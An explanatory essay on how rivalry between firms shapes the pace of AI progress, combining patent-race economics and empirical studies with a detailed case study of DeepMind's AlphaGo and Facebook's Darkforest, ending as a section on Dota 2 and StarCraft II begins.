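# How competition between firms affects the pace of AI progress, from game-playing systems to general models

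## How rivalry could change the pace of research, and how pace is measured

Since about 2013, a small number of technology companies have competed to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They began with games. Google, which bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and Facebook both worked on the board game Go. OpenAI, a laboratory founded in San Francisco in 2015, worked on the video game Dota 2 while DeepMind worked on StarCraft II. Later the same firms, along with Anthropic and others, turned to general models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, which handle many kinds of task. AI systems improved very quickly over these years, and people often attribute this to competition.

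That explanation is plausible but hard to test, because firms enter a race when a field becomes promising. If a new method or cheaper chips bring a problem within reach, more firms will work on it and one will solve it sooner, even if no firm pays attention to the others. Rivalry and progress then rise together although neither causes the other. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, documented part of this pattern in structural biology, where laboratories compete to be first to publish the shape of a protein. The proteins with the highest scientific potential drew the most competition, so comparing crowded projects with uncrowded ones would mix up the effect of competition with the effect of the proteins' potential.

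Measuring the effect of rivalry means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so anyone who says that competition sped up or slowed AI progress is relying on an estimate of it.

### Systems, compute and ratings

The game-playing systems learned largely by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards for good outcomes such as winning. Much of this training was self-play, in which a system plays against copies of itself and so faces a stronger opponent as it improves. General models first learn to predict text and other data, and their developers then train them further with reinforcement learning.

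Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a useful measure of effort because it applies to both Go programs and chatbots. A developer can build a more capable system by using more compute or by finding a method that uses the same compute more efficiently.

Capability in games is usually measured by Elo rating, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. Under the standard formula, a player 200 points ahead should score about 76 percent, and a player 400 points ahead about 91 percent. Only the differences are meaningful, so ratings from separate pools of players cannot be compared directly. General models have no single scale of this kind, and developers report the models' scores on many separate tests.

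### Four things called pace

In the strict sense, pace is how fast the frontier moves, where the frontier is the best capability that any developer has reached at a given date. In practice people use the word for at least four things:

- research progress, meaning how fast researchers find better methods;
- internal capability, meaning how fast the best system inside a laboratory improves, whether or not outsiders know about it;
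- public release, meaning how early and how often products reach users;
- spending on chips, buildings and salaries.

Rivalry can change one of these without changing the others. Suppose a laboratory's internal systems improve at a steady rate and the laboratory holds each one back for six months before release. A rival appears, and over the next year the laboratory cuts the delay to two months. Users see sixteen months' worth of improvement in those twelve months, which looks like acceleration even though the research has not sped up. In the year after that, they see twelve months' worth again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes such a lag between internal and deployed capability in its model of competing AI firms.

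Spending can also be a misleading measure of pace. If several firms bid for the same few hundred researchers and the same limited supply of chips, salaries and chip prices rise, and the firms may together pay far more for only a little more research.

### What a rival adds and what it takes away

A rival can raise the pace most directly by making a firm spend more, or start earlier, than it otherwise would. An executive who fears coming second may approve a larger training run, or start a project two years before it looks commercially sensible. Firms also learn from one another's research through papers, released code and people who change jobs, which economists call spillover. Sometimes just knowing that a method works is enough for a competitor to drop nine of the ten directions it was exploring.

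But rivalry can slow research by giving laboratories a reason to keep their results secret. Two laboratories that do so may solve the same problem twice, and they will repeat each other's failures, which firms rarely publish in any case. Rivalry also divides talent and compute among several firms, possibly leaving none with enough for the largest experiments.

The history of the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, suggests how these channels interact. In 1956 Bell settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with inventions that built on closely matched patents from other companies. Free licensing led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications, probably because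 Bell still controlled the telephone market and outsiders had no way to sell what they made there with its knowledge. Spillovers seem to raise the pace of innovation where other firms can act on them.

### The patent race

Since the 1970s, economists have studied these forces with a model called the patent race, in which several firms spend on research toward the same invention and the first to succeed takes most or all of the gain. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) set out a version that many later studies build on.

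In this model, each of *n* identical firms pays a sum *x* at the outset, which determines its success rate, *h(x)*. Over any short stretch of time, the firm's chance of success is *h(x)* multiplied by the length of that stretch. The rate stays constant, so a firm that has failed for three years is no closer to success than it was on the first day. Because the firms' attempts are independent, their rates add up to *n* × *h(x)*. The average wait until the first success is one divided by this total, and each firm's chance of winning is its own rate divided by the total.

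In Loury's model, a new entrant lowers every other firm's chance of winning, so each firm spends less. The first success still comes sooner on average, because the extra firm more than makes up for the cuts, as long as firms do not react too strongly to one another's spending. Loury also found that each firm spends more than would be best for society, because it counts the prize it might win but ignores that part of its gain is its rivals' loss.

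The finding that each firm spends less depends on how research costs are modelled. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, let firms pay a running cost until someone succeeds, on top of a fixed sum at the start. A rival then lowers a firm's chance of winning but also shortens the time for which the firm has to pay, and the result is reversed, with each firm spending more as rivals enter. AI developers have both kinds of cost, since they commit money to data centres well in advance and pay researchers month by month. The theory therefore does not settle whether a new competitor makes an existing laboratory spend more. In both models, however, the first success comes sooner when more firms compete.

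Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, distinguished two kinds of competition. Competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society, while competition in the market for current products lowers it relative to monopoly. AI firms compete in both ways, since they race to build the next model while undercutting each other's prices on the current one. Dasgupta and Stiglitz added that a market may produce research that is too fast and takes too few risks. A field can therefore reach its next milestone early while neglecting the riskier research on which later milestones depend.

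### A worked example

A firm with a success rate of 0.2 a year has about an 18 percent chance of succeeding within the first year and takes 5 years on average. If a second, equal firm enters with its own budget, the combined rate is 0.4 and the average wait for the first success falls to 2.5 years.

Suppose instead that the second firm brings no new money, and the two firms evenly split a fixed pool of investors, chips and researchers. The effect on pace then depends on returns to scale, meaning how the success rate responds to spending. If the rate is proportional to the square root of spending, each firm has 71 percent of the single firm's original rate, so their combined rate is higher than before. The combined rate is lower if the success rate is proportional to spending to the power 1.5, because each firm then has only 35 percent of the original rate.

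| Case | Rate of each firm | Combined rate | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm with the whole budget | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 years |
| Two firms, each with its own full budget | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 years |
| Two firms split one budget, square-root returns | 0.141 | 0.283 | about 3.5 years |
| Two firms split one budget, proportional returns | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 years |
| Two firms split one budget, returns to the power 1.5 | 0.071 | 0.141 | about 7.1 years |

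Whether rivalry speeds up or slows research thus depends on returns to scale and on whether rivalry enlarges the total budget. These two factors can offset each other. If progress scales with budget to the power 1.5, two firms match a single firm when their combined budget is about 26 percent larger than the single firm's, and they progress faster than it if their budget is larger still.

It is unclear which row describes AI. Loury allowed for rising returns at low levels of spending and diminishing returns later, and a similar pattern seems reasonable for AI. A large training run needs many chips working together, and a laboratory with half as many may be unable to attempt it at all. But small groups can test new ideas on small budgets, and a tenth team on the same question probably adds less than the second did. The example also assumes that the two firms' attempts are independent. The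 second firm adds less than the table shows if both follow the same mistaken idea, and more if they learn from each other's failures.

### Leaders, laggards and incumbents

In Loury's model, firms choose their spending once and do not observe each other afterwards. Later models let firms follow their rivals' progress. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) had two players move toward a finishing line. They found that the winner often behaves exactly as if there were no rival, and that competition otherwise affects the winner only in the first stage. This is because a player who can see that the race is lost gives up, which leaves the leader without competition.

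When progress depends on luck as well as effort, as in *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the laggard no longer gives up at once. The leader still makes the greater effort, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reaches much the same conclusion for a two-stage race, in which both firms increase their effort if the follower catches up.

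A firm that has fallen behind may also be able to recover, and *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes two ways. If the research has several separate steps, a firm that is behind on the current step can still jump ahead on the next one. And if each firm learns of its rival's progress only after a delay, a follower can catch up before the leader responds. Secrecy slows research by causing duplication, but by creating this delay it may also keep a second firm in the race.

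If these models are roughly right, rivalry should matter most when firms are close together and know it, and little when one is far ahead. One can check this against the record of each contest. People may not behave as the models assume, however. In an exploratory analysis of a laboratory game, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that players who fell behind chose the faster and riskier option more often.

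The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that an established firm has a further reason to go slowly, now called the replacement effect. Suppose a company earns 100 a year from its present product and would earn 150 from a better one that makes the old one obsolete. It would gain 50 by innovating, while a newcomer with no product to lose would gain the full 150. Unless a rival threatens to replace its product, the incumbent therefore has the weaker incentive to innovate, even if it has the better laboratory.

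Once the newcomer looks likely to succeed, the incumbent can no longer count on keeping its 100. If the newcomer's success would leave it with nothing, then succeeding first is worth 150 to the incumbent as well. Dasgupta and Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, a monopolist profits by moving before its potential competitors do and so keeping its monopoly. A small entrant could therefore speed up research a good deal without doing much itself, by removing a large company's reason to wait.

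### The inverted U

Some of these arguments imply that competition speeds innovation up, and others that it slows innovation down. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), the best-known attempt to reconcile them, found that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases, so a graph of the relationship looks like an upside-down U.

"Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" uses data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 firms in seventeen industries, all listed on the London Stock Exchange. It measures innovation by the number of American patents each firm held, weighted by how often later patents cited them. It measures competition as one minus the industry's average profit margin, where a firm's margin is its operating profit, less the cost of its capital, as a share of sales. A score of 1 therefore means that firms make no profit after paying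 for capital. The fitted curve of innovation against competition peaks at about 0.95, where profits are roughly 5 percent of sales. This peak is close to the sample median, so the data include many observations on both sides of it.

In their explanation, the effect of competition depends on how far apart the firms are. When two firms are level, tough competition leaves both with thin profits, so each has a strong reason to pull ahead. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. When one firm trails, tough competition means it would earn little even if it caught up, so it tries less hard. They call this the Schumpeterian effect, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that the prospect of monopoly profit motivates firms to innovate.

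Competition also changes how many industries have evenly matched firms and how many have a leader and a laggard. When competition is weak, evenly matched firms have little reason to try to get ahead, so industries stay level for a long time and many firms are in a position to respond if competition increases. Under fierce competition, one firm soon gets ahead and the laggard has little reason to catch up, so industries spend most of their time in the state where more competition discourages innovation. This implies that the technological gap between leading and trailing firms should be wider in more competitive industries, and that the U should be steeper where firms are closer together. Both predictions held in the data.

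Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that competition and innovation influence each other, since a successful innovator may drive its competitors out. They therefore looked at changes in competition that came from government policy: the privatisations of the Thatcher years, the European single market, and interventions by the British competition authority. The relationship still followed an inverted U. The inverted U also appeared when they measured innovation by research spending, but they had far fewer observations and the estimates were not statistically significant.

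It is doubtful how much of this carries over to AI, because the evidence consists of patents in British industries such as cars, steel and brewing, and it concerns competition over prices rather than a race to be first. Nobody has placed the AI industry on the curve. The point that close rivals push each other, while distant ones may not, does seem likely to carry over, and it agrees with Harris and Vickers.

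### Separating cause from coincidence

Economists have a few ways to estimate how fast research would have progressed with more or less rivalry, and all of them require something that changed the level of rivalry without also changing how promising the field was.

In 1984 the American courts broke up the Bell System, separating its local telephone companies from the rest of the business so that Bell could no longer shut competing equipment makers and long-distance carriers out of the local networks. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. After the breakup, patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19 percent relative to the comparison group (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 31 percent). Bell's own patenting fell by about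 24 percent, although its number of top inventions held up. The gain came from other companies and covered a wider range of technical approaches than before. This is good evidence that a dominant firm can hold back a field by keeping others out, but it is less direct evidence about two laboratories that are already free to compete and are racing for the same result.

Hill and Stein found that teams finished work on the more promising, more contested proteins faster and at lower quality. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, scientists in the most competitive races deposited their results about two months sooner than those working on lower-priority proteins. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first. This suggests that the race itself was at least part of the cause, because if the promising proteins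 were just easier, everyone should have finished them quickly. Since some of the speed came from doing lower-quality work, a completion date alone is a poor measure of progress.

Where no such event or comparison group exists, researchers can build a model of an industry, fit it to data, and then remove a competitor from the model. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, did this for the two companies that made nearly all processors for personal computers between 1993 and 2004. They measured innovation by the speed of the chips on standard tests, which is closer than patent counts to how people measure AI. They estimated that Intel alone would have improved its chips 4.2 percent faster than the industry did with AMD in it, but that prices would have been 50 percent higher. The difference in pace is small, since performance that doubled every seven quarters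 would have doubled about every 6.7 instead.

The reason is that most buyers already owned a computer, so Intel had to offer a much better chip to make them buy again, and without AMD it would have earned more on each upgrade. If first-time buyers had arrived fast enough, the result would have reversed. The result also depended on spillovers. Two firms innovated faster than one when spillovers were moderate, but the monopolist was faster when there were none or when they were large. People who subscribe to an AI model do not own last year's version, so Intel's reason to innovate does not easily apply to AI firms. The study is more useful as a warning that whether competition speeds up or slows innovation can depend on details of an industry that have little to do with research.

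The effect of rivalry is harder to measure in AI than in any of these cases. There are only a handful of leading firms, no court has broken one up, and there is no second AI industry without rivalry for comparison. A single quick success is also only weak evidence that a rival caused it. In the worked example, a lone firm succeeds within two and a half years about 39 percent of the time, compared with about 63 percent for two firms with full budgets.

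The evidence therefore depends heavily on documents and their timing. In *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson studied racing among ten large drug companies using internal data on individual research programmes. The equivalent for AI would be dated emails, budgets and court records. If a firm raised its budget or moved a deadline just after a rival's announcement, and its managers gave the rival as the reason, then the rivalry very probably changed the decision. If the budget was already rising before anyone knew of the rival, it probably did not. Even a clear document shows only what the firm decided to do. Working out whether the decision brought the result forward also requires measurements of capability from before and after, and a rough estimate of what cheaper chips and published methods would have delivered anyway.

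## Go: Google and Facebook, 2013 to 2017

Go is one of the better cases for studying how fast AI would have progressed without competition between firms, because enthusiasts had rated game-playing programs for decades before Google and Facebook took an interest. Their records show how fast programs improved when most of the people writing them worked alone or in small groups.

### Chess and Go before the large companies

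Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. Grace (2013) collected the ratings in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* and estimated, from very noisy data, that faster hardware accounted for about half of the gain. In *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's year-end ratings of the best program from 1984 to 2018. No jump equaled ten years of ordinary progress. The most notable equaled four years and came in 2008, after the association had moved to faster test machines at about the time a strong new program appeared. Even IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no visible effect on the trend for other programs.

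Grace also considered whether sharing code had sped up progress in chess. Houdini was the top-rated program in 2013, and its author credited two open-source programs with much of its strength. But the ratings showed no corresponding general acceleration, so shared code may have affected who led more than how fast the best programs improved.

In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number needed for an even game measures the gap between two players. One stone corresponds roughly to one amateur rank, called a dan at the higher levels. Grace estimated that Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades, again with roughly half of the improvement due to hardware. Progress was more uneven than in chess. In a series of prize matches against strong young players, the handicap at which programs could win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen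 in one year, but did not fall in another three-year period.

Individuals or pairs wrote many of the leading Go programs, including Zen and Crazy Stone, and university groups wrote most of the rest. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little to improve Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, until a new search method let programmers use the extra power.

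It is therefore reasonable to guess that Go programs would have improved by one stone a year without large companies, at least for a few years. This is uncertain because neural networks were improving quickly and the small teams would have adopted them too.

### The bidding for DeepMind

DeepMind began in 2010 as an independent company. In 2013 it published a system that learned Atari video games by reinforcement learning. David Silver, who worked on its Go research, and Demis Hassabis, its co-founder, wrote in the blog post *AlphaGo* (2016) that by 2014 the company's algorithms had learned dozens of these games from the pixels on the screen. The method needed few instructions about any particular game, which is probably much of the reason a small company without a major product attracted larger ones.

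Facebook, Google and the entrepreneur Elon Musk all tried to buy DeepMind. Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), describes the sale, and a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong summarises the account. DeepMind was running short of money, partly because Peter Thiel, an early investor, had decided by late 2012 that it was too expensive and too mainstream to invest in further. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned the offer down after talking with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, because Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google credibly promised enough computing power and bought DeepMind in 2014.

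Competition between the buyers may have affected research in two ways. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, boasted about it to Google's co-founder Larry Page, and the *Book review* gives this as a possible reason for Google's offer. Having several offers also let Hassabis choose the buyer with the most computing power over the one with the most money. With only one bidder, DeepMind might have had to accept that bidder's terms.

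But a bidding war also raises the price, and the extra money goes to shareholders rather than to experiments. DeepMind might also have found funding elsewhere. According to the review, OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough as independent companies, though with difficulty. The sale probably sped up DeepMind's work, since Silver and Hassabis wrote that their Go program needed a huge amount of computing power and that they made extensive use of Google's cloud service. It is less clear that Google would have stayed away if Facebook had never bid.

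### How Darkforest and AlphaGo chose moves

A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. The strongest programs before 2015 used Monte Carlo tree search. Such a program plays thousands of fast simulated games, called rollouts, from the current position to the end and records who wins each one. As it does so, it runs more rollouts through the moves that have done well so far. To play thousands of rollouts, the program has to choose moves crudely, so the winner of a rollout is often not the player who would win with good play.

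In December 2014, two groups showed that neural networks could provide some of the judgement that Go programs lacked. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network at Google and DeepMind to predict the moves of expert players. It was right 55 percent of the time, and it beat the older program GnuGo in 97 percent of games without searching ahead. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained a similar network at the University of Edinburgh, which was right 41 and 44 percent of the time on two collections of games. Networks of this type had recently transformed image recognition, and a program can treat a Go board as a small image. The two groups published the idea in the same month, which suggests that earlier work had made it easy to find, and the Edinburgh researchers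 found it without taking part in a corporate race.

Facebook followed in May 2015, when its researchers began work on a program called Darkforest, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes the program, which built directly on both of the December 2014 papers. This is a clear case of spillover from Google to a competitor.

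Darkforest's main component was a policy network, which gives each possible move a probability. Tian and Zhu trained it to predict the next three moves, not just the next one, and this raised its win rate against the open-source program Pachi by 10 to 15 percentage points. The full program then combined the network with tree search:

1. At each position in the search, Darkforest kept only the network's top three or five moves.
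2. It chose among these with a standard rule that balances moves with a good record against moves it had rarely tried.
3. On reaching a new position, it played a rollout to the end using handwritten rules and small patterns of stones.
4. It added the result to the record of every move on the path.

The program could therefore judge positions only through rollouts. Tian and Zhu reported that it remained weak in local fights, partly because the network's top choices might not include the one move that would save a group of stones.

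DeepMind's AlphaGo also had a policy network, which learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs. DeepMind then improved a copy of this network through self-play, and the copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the original. DeepMind used the improved copy to generate training data for a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*).

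When the value network was trained on whole human games, it memorised how those games ended, because successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same result. Silver and colleagues avoided this by training it on one position from each of 30 million self-play games. A single evaluation by the resulting network was nearly as accurate as averaging rollouts played by the improved policy network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

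During a game, AlphaGo's search repeatedly picked the move with the highest value of *Q* + *u*. Here *Q* is the average result of the simulations that have passed through the move. The bonus *u* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*), where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move with a probability of 0.4 that the search has tried nine times has a bonus proportional to 0.04, while an untried move with a probability of 0.1 has one proportional to 0.1. The search therefore started with the moves the policy network rated most probable, but went back to less-tried moves unless the first ones kept producing good results. At each new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate and the result of one rollout. When the search ended, it played the move it had tried most often.

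The two policy networks were about equally good. Both predicted roughly 57 percent of human moves, although on different test sets. Darkforest lacked AlphaGo's value network and the self-play needed to train it. DeepMind also trained its networks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most neural networks) for about four weeks in total, whereas Tian and Zhu trained a network on four GPUs in about two weeks. If the chips were comparable, DeepMind used about 25 times as much computing.

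### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

The order of events matters for judging whether either company was responding to the other.

| Date | Google and DeepMind | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Publish their move-prediction network | |
| May 2015 | | Starts work on Darkforest |
| 31 August 2015 | | Opens Darkforest to players on KGS, an online Go server |
| 5–9 October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in private | |
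| November 2015 | Submit the AlphaGo paper to *Nature* on the 11th | Publishes its first Darkforest paper |
| January 2016 | Announce AlphaGo and publish the paper | Zuckerberg posts about Facebook's Go research hours earlier |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie 3–0 | |
| October 2017 | Publish AlphaGo Zero | |

In October 2015, Fan Hui became the first professional to lose an even game of full-sized Go to a computer. He lost the formal games to AlphaGo 5–0 but won two of five informal games played with less time per move. AlphaGo was therefore clearly stronger than a minor professional at that point, but could still lose to one.

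Zuckerberg wrote in his post that computers were getting close to beating the best human players and that Facebook had built a fast, strong program in six months. AlphaGo had won its match nearly four months earlier, so the post could affect only publicity, whether or not he knew what DeepMind was about to announce.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, by four games to one (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). It then won all three games against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, according to the chess news site ChessBase. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, won 89 out of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, calculated that programs had taken more than thirty years to get from the level of a human beginner to that of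 the best players. The last part, from strong amateur to better than any human, took about two years.

### Algorithm, hardware or effort

Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had expected a victory over a top professional to take at least another ten years. In his essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the Lee Sedol match began, Brundage thought the achievement impressive but less sudden than this suggested. Nobody had surveyed experts properly, and some had been more optimistic. The games researcher Michael Bowling had said in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in Go ratings and predicted superhuman play in four years, about a year too early.

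Brundage argued mainly from differences in staff and hardware. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, compared with one or two at Facebook, and AlphaGo ran on far more hardware than any earlier Go program. He proposed tracking two frontiers, one for small teams with modest hardware and one for large teams with huge amounts of it. Comparing AlphaGo on a cluster with Crazy Stone on one computer mixes the two frontiers.

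The ratings in Silver and colleagues' paper allow a rough separation. The program descriptions below refer to AlphaGo unless otherwise stated.

| Program | Processors (CPUs) | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen | 8 | 0 | 1888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1929 |
| Search with neither neural network | 48 | 0 | 1457 |
| Policy network but no value network | 48 | 8 | 2416 |
| Complete program, one GPU | 48 | 1 | 2181 |
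| Complete program, two GPUs | 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| Complete program, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| Complete program, distributed | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| Complete program, largest cluster | 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

The distributed version, which played Fan Hui, won 77 percent of its games against the single-machine version, which corresponds to about 210 Elo points by the standard formula. The gap in the table is 250 because the fitted ratings also account for games between other versions. The distributed version used 22 times as many GPUs and 25 times as many CPUs, so each doubling of hardware added roughly 50 points. For earlier Go programs, Grace had reported around 100 points per doubling in the middle of the range, with smaller gains higher up. AlphaGo's largest cluster added only another 28 points.

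AlphaGo therefore had most of its lead even without the cluster, since the single-machine version was 961 points ahead of Crazy Stone. But Brundage pointed out that this machine still had eight GPUs, and that with one GPU AlphaGo was only slightly better than the existing programs. The one-GPU version led by about 250 points. He also noted that the best programs had improved since DeepMind ran its tournament. Zen had started using neural networks and briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, while Darkforest had gained two or three dan in a few months.

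These points account for only part of the jump. The one-GPU result is unusually low, and adding a second GPU raised the rating by 557 points, to 809 above Crazy Stone. A small team could have afforded a second GPU. AlphaGo also had two seconds per move in these tests, compared with five for Crazy Stone, so it was stronger on few GPUs than the table shows.

Darkforest, running on 44 GPUs, held a 5-dan rank on KGS, which Tian and Zhu described as on par with Zen and Crazy Stone. AlphaGo, running on eight GPUs, was far stronger than those programs. The machines differed in other ways, and AlphaGo had more CPUs for its rollouts, but the extra GPUs clearly did not help Darkforest as much as the value network helped AlphaGo. Removing the value network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 474 points. Without either its policy or value network, AlphaGo's search was weaker than Crazy Stone, even though it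 had more CPUs.

The jump can also be measured in years. Silver and colleagues equated 230 Elo points with about one amateur dan, and Grace's trend was about one stone a year. On this basis, the single-machine AlphaGo was about four years ahead of Crazy Stone and the distributed version about five. Handicap games support a similar estimate, because the single-machine version won 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it four stones. Counting Zen's latest improvement might reduce the lead by another year. The conversion is crude because a dan may not equal the same number of Elo points at every level, but a jump of three to five years is unusually large compared with the chess record.

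Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a jump. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, argued that AlphaGo contained very little new technology and yet broke the trend in Go performance. Brundage would probably accept both points. He objected that the old trend described small teams, so it could not predict what would happen when a large company put in more people and machines. He added that hardware from an earlier decade probably could not have supported AlphaGo's methods, so the project may have become worth trying only around 2015. In that case, cheaper computing explains much of the timing, regardless of who was competing.

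Secrecy also made progress look more sudden than it was. DeepMind published its first Go network in December 2014 and nothing comparable on Go for thirteen months, then revealed a program that had already beaten a professional. DeepMind's internal ratings from that period might show much more gradual improvement.

Hardware explains even less of AlphaGo's later progress. Brundage had extrapolated from DeepMind's tests that more computing power and longer thinking time might by themselves bring AlphaGo close to Lee Sedol's level, although he also expected better algorithms. By May 2017, according to Andy Okun, who reported from the Ke Jie match, AlphaGo ran on a single machine and needed a tenth of the computation it had used against Lee Sedol. Because AlphaGo had become stronger while using less computation per game, its gains must have come from better training, better methods or both.

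### Whether Facebook made DeepMind faster

Facebook had almost no opportunity to speed up the Fan Hui match. DeepMind and Google researchers had published on Go five months before Darkforest began, and Silver's interest in the game went back to his 2009 doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning and search. The first public version of Darkforest appeared on KGS five weeks before the match and played at about the level of the weakest dan players. AlphaGo's three main training runs alone took over four weeks, so DeepMind could hardly have seen Darkforest, designed a response and trained it in time. Facebook's first paper came out after the match.

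DeepMind might have heard about Facebook's plans earlier, since few people worked on computer Go and many of them knew one another. No known email or budget shows DeepMind adding staff or moving a deadline because of Facebook. The best evidence that its leaders were paying attention comes from after the match. Brundage reported that in early 2016 Hassabis told a conference audience that Darkforest had lost to Zen in a recent tournament. Tian and Zhu blamed that loss on a fault in the program's time management, without which it would have finished first instead of third. Hassabis was evidently following Facebook's results closely enough to discuss them, but by then AlphaGo was far ahead.

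DeepMind's behaviour after January 2016 is further evidence against a large effect from its rivalry with Facebook. It knew it had a wide lead, and nothing Facebook had published threatened that lead. If the rivalry had been driving the project, DeepMind would have had reason to slow down. Instead it hired Fan Hui to help, and by the end of 2017 it had beaten the two most famous players in the world and rebuilt the system to learn without human games. Beating the human champions was a goal in itself, and DeepMind had publicly committed to playing Lee Sedol. This fits reasonably well with Harris and Vickers's model, in which a clear leader acts as if it had no rival.

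Facebook looks more like the firm that reacted. Darkforest used Google's published research, and Zuckerberg wanted the public to know about the project. But Facebook never put more than a few people on it, and by March 2016 the strongest version of Darkforest was offline, which Brundage linked to AlphaGo's victory. Facebook resembles the laggard in the same model, which gives up once the race is lost, although it may simply have wanted the 64 GPUs for other work.

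If Facebook had ignored Go, AlphaGo would very probably have beaten Fan Hui at about the same time. DeepMind's absence would have made much more difference. Zen and Darkforest were both improving with neural networks, so another program would probably have beaten a leading professional within a few years, but someone would first have had to develop something like the value network. Most of the acceleration therefore came from one large company taking up a problem that small teams had worked on. Competition between large companies could have contributed earlier by helping to bring about DeepMind's sale to Google, but this is only plausible.

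### How long the followers took

After AlphaGo's victories, other companies had a proven method to follow, though DeepMind released neither its code nor its trained networks. The Chinese company Tencent built a program called Fine Art, which won the UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament in Tokyo, in March 2017, about seventeen months after the Fan Hui match and fourteen after the *Nature* paper. Fine Art never played AlphaGo, so it is uncertain when it reached the level of the version that beat Fan Hui. AlphaGo had improved a great deal between that match and the tournament.

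Public attempts to reproduce AlphaGo made little progress at first. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) attributed this to the difficulty of obtaining hundreds of thousands of expert games. This difficulty may have stopped some amateurs, but it does not explain Facebook's delay, because Tian and Zhu already had about 170,000 games from the same server DeepMind used. The computing power needed for self-play and the work of building the value network seem more likely obstacles for a company.

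The AlphaGo Zero paper made AlphaGo much easier to copy. It described a single network that both proposed moves and estimated the winner, trained only on data from self-play. Facebook reimplemented AlphaGo Zero as ELF OpenGo, which it released in May 2018, about seven months after the paper and two and a half years after the Fan Hui match. ELF OpenGo reached superhuman strength after two weeks of training on 2,000 GPUs, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), and won all twenty of its games against top professionals. Tencent also released PhoenixGo, a program based on AlphaGo Zero, together with a trained network, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

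These releases in turn helped people outside the large companies. Leela Zero, another reimplementation, relied on volunteers who donated computing time, and at various points it also trained on data from ELF OpenGo's stronger networks. KataGo, an open-source program, changed the training method itself. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reported that KataGo passed ELF OpenGo's final network after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. It learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo and won 246 of 400 games in one match. Less than three years after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a project with a few dozen GPUs had produced a stronger Go program than Facebook had trained on 2,000.

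## Dota 2 and StarCraft II: OpenAI and DeepMind, 2016 to 2019

While DeepMind was finishing its work on Go, DeepMind and OpenAI each took up a harder game. OpenAI chose Dota 2, in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. DeepMind chose StarCraft II, in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight. Both games run continuously instead of in turns, and each player sees only part of the map. A program playing Dota 2 makes about 20,000 decisions in one match, over a hundred times as many as in a game of Go.

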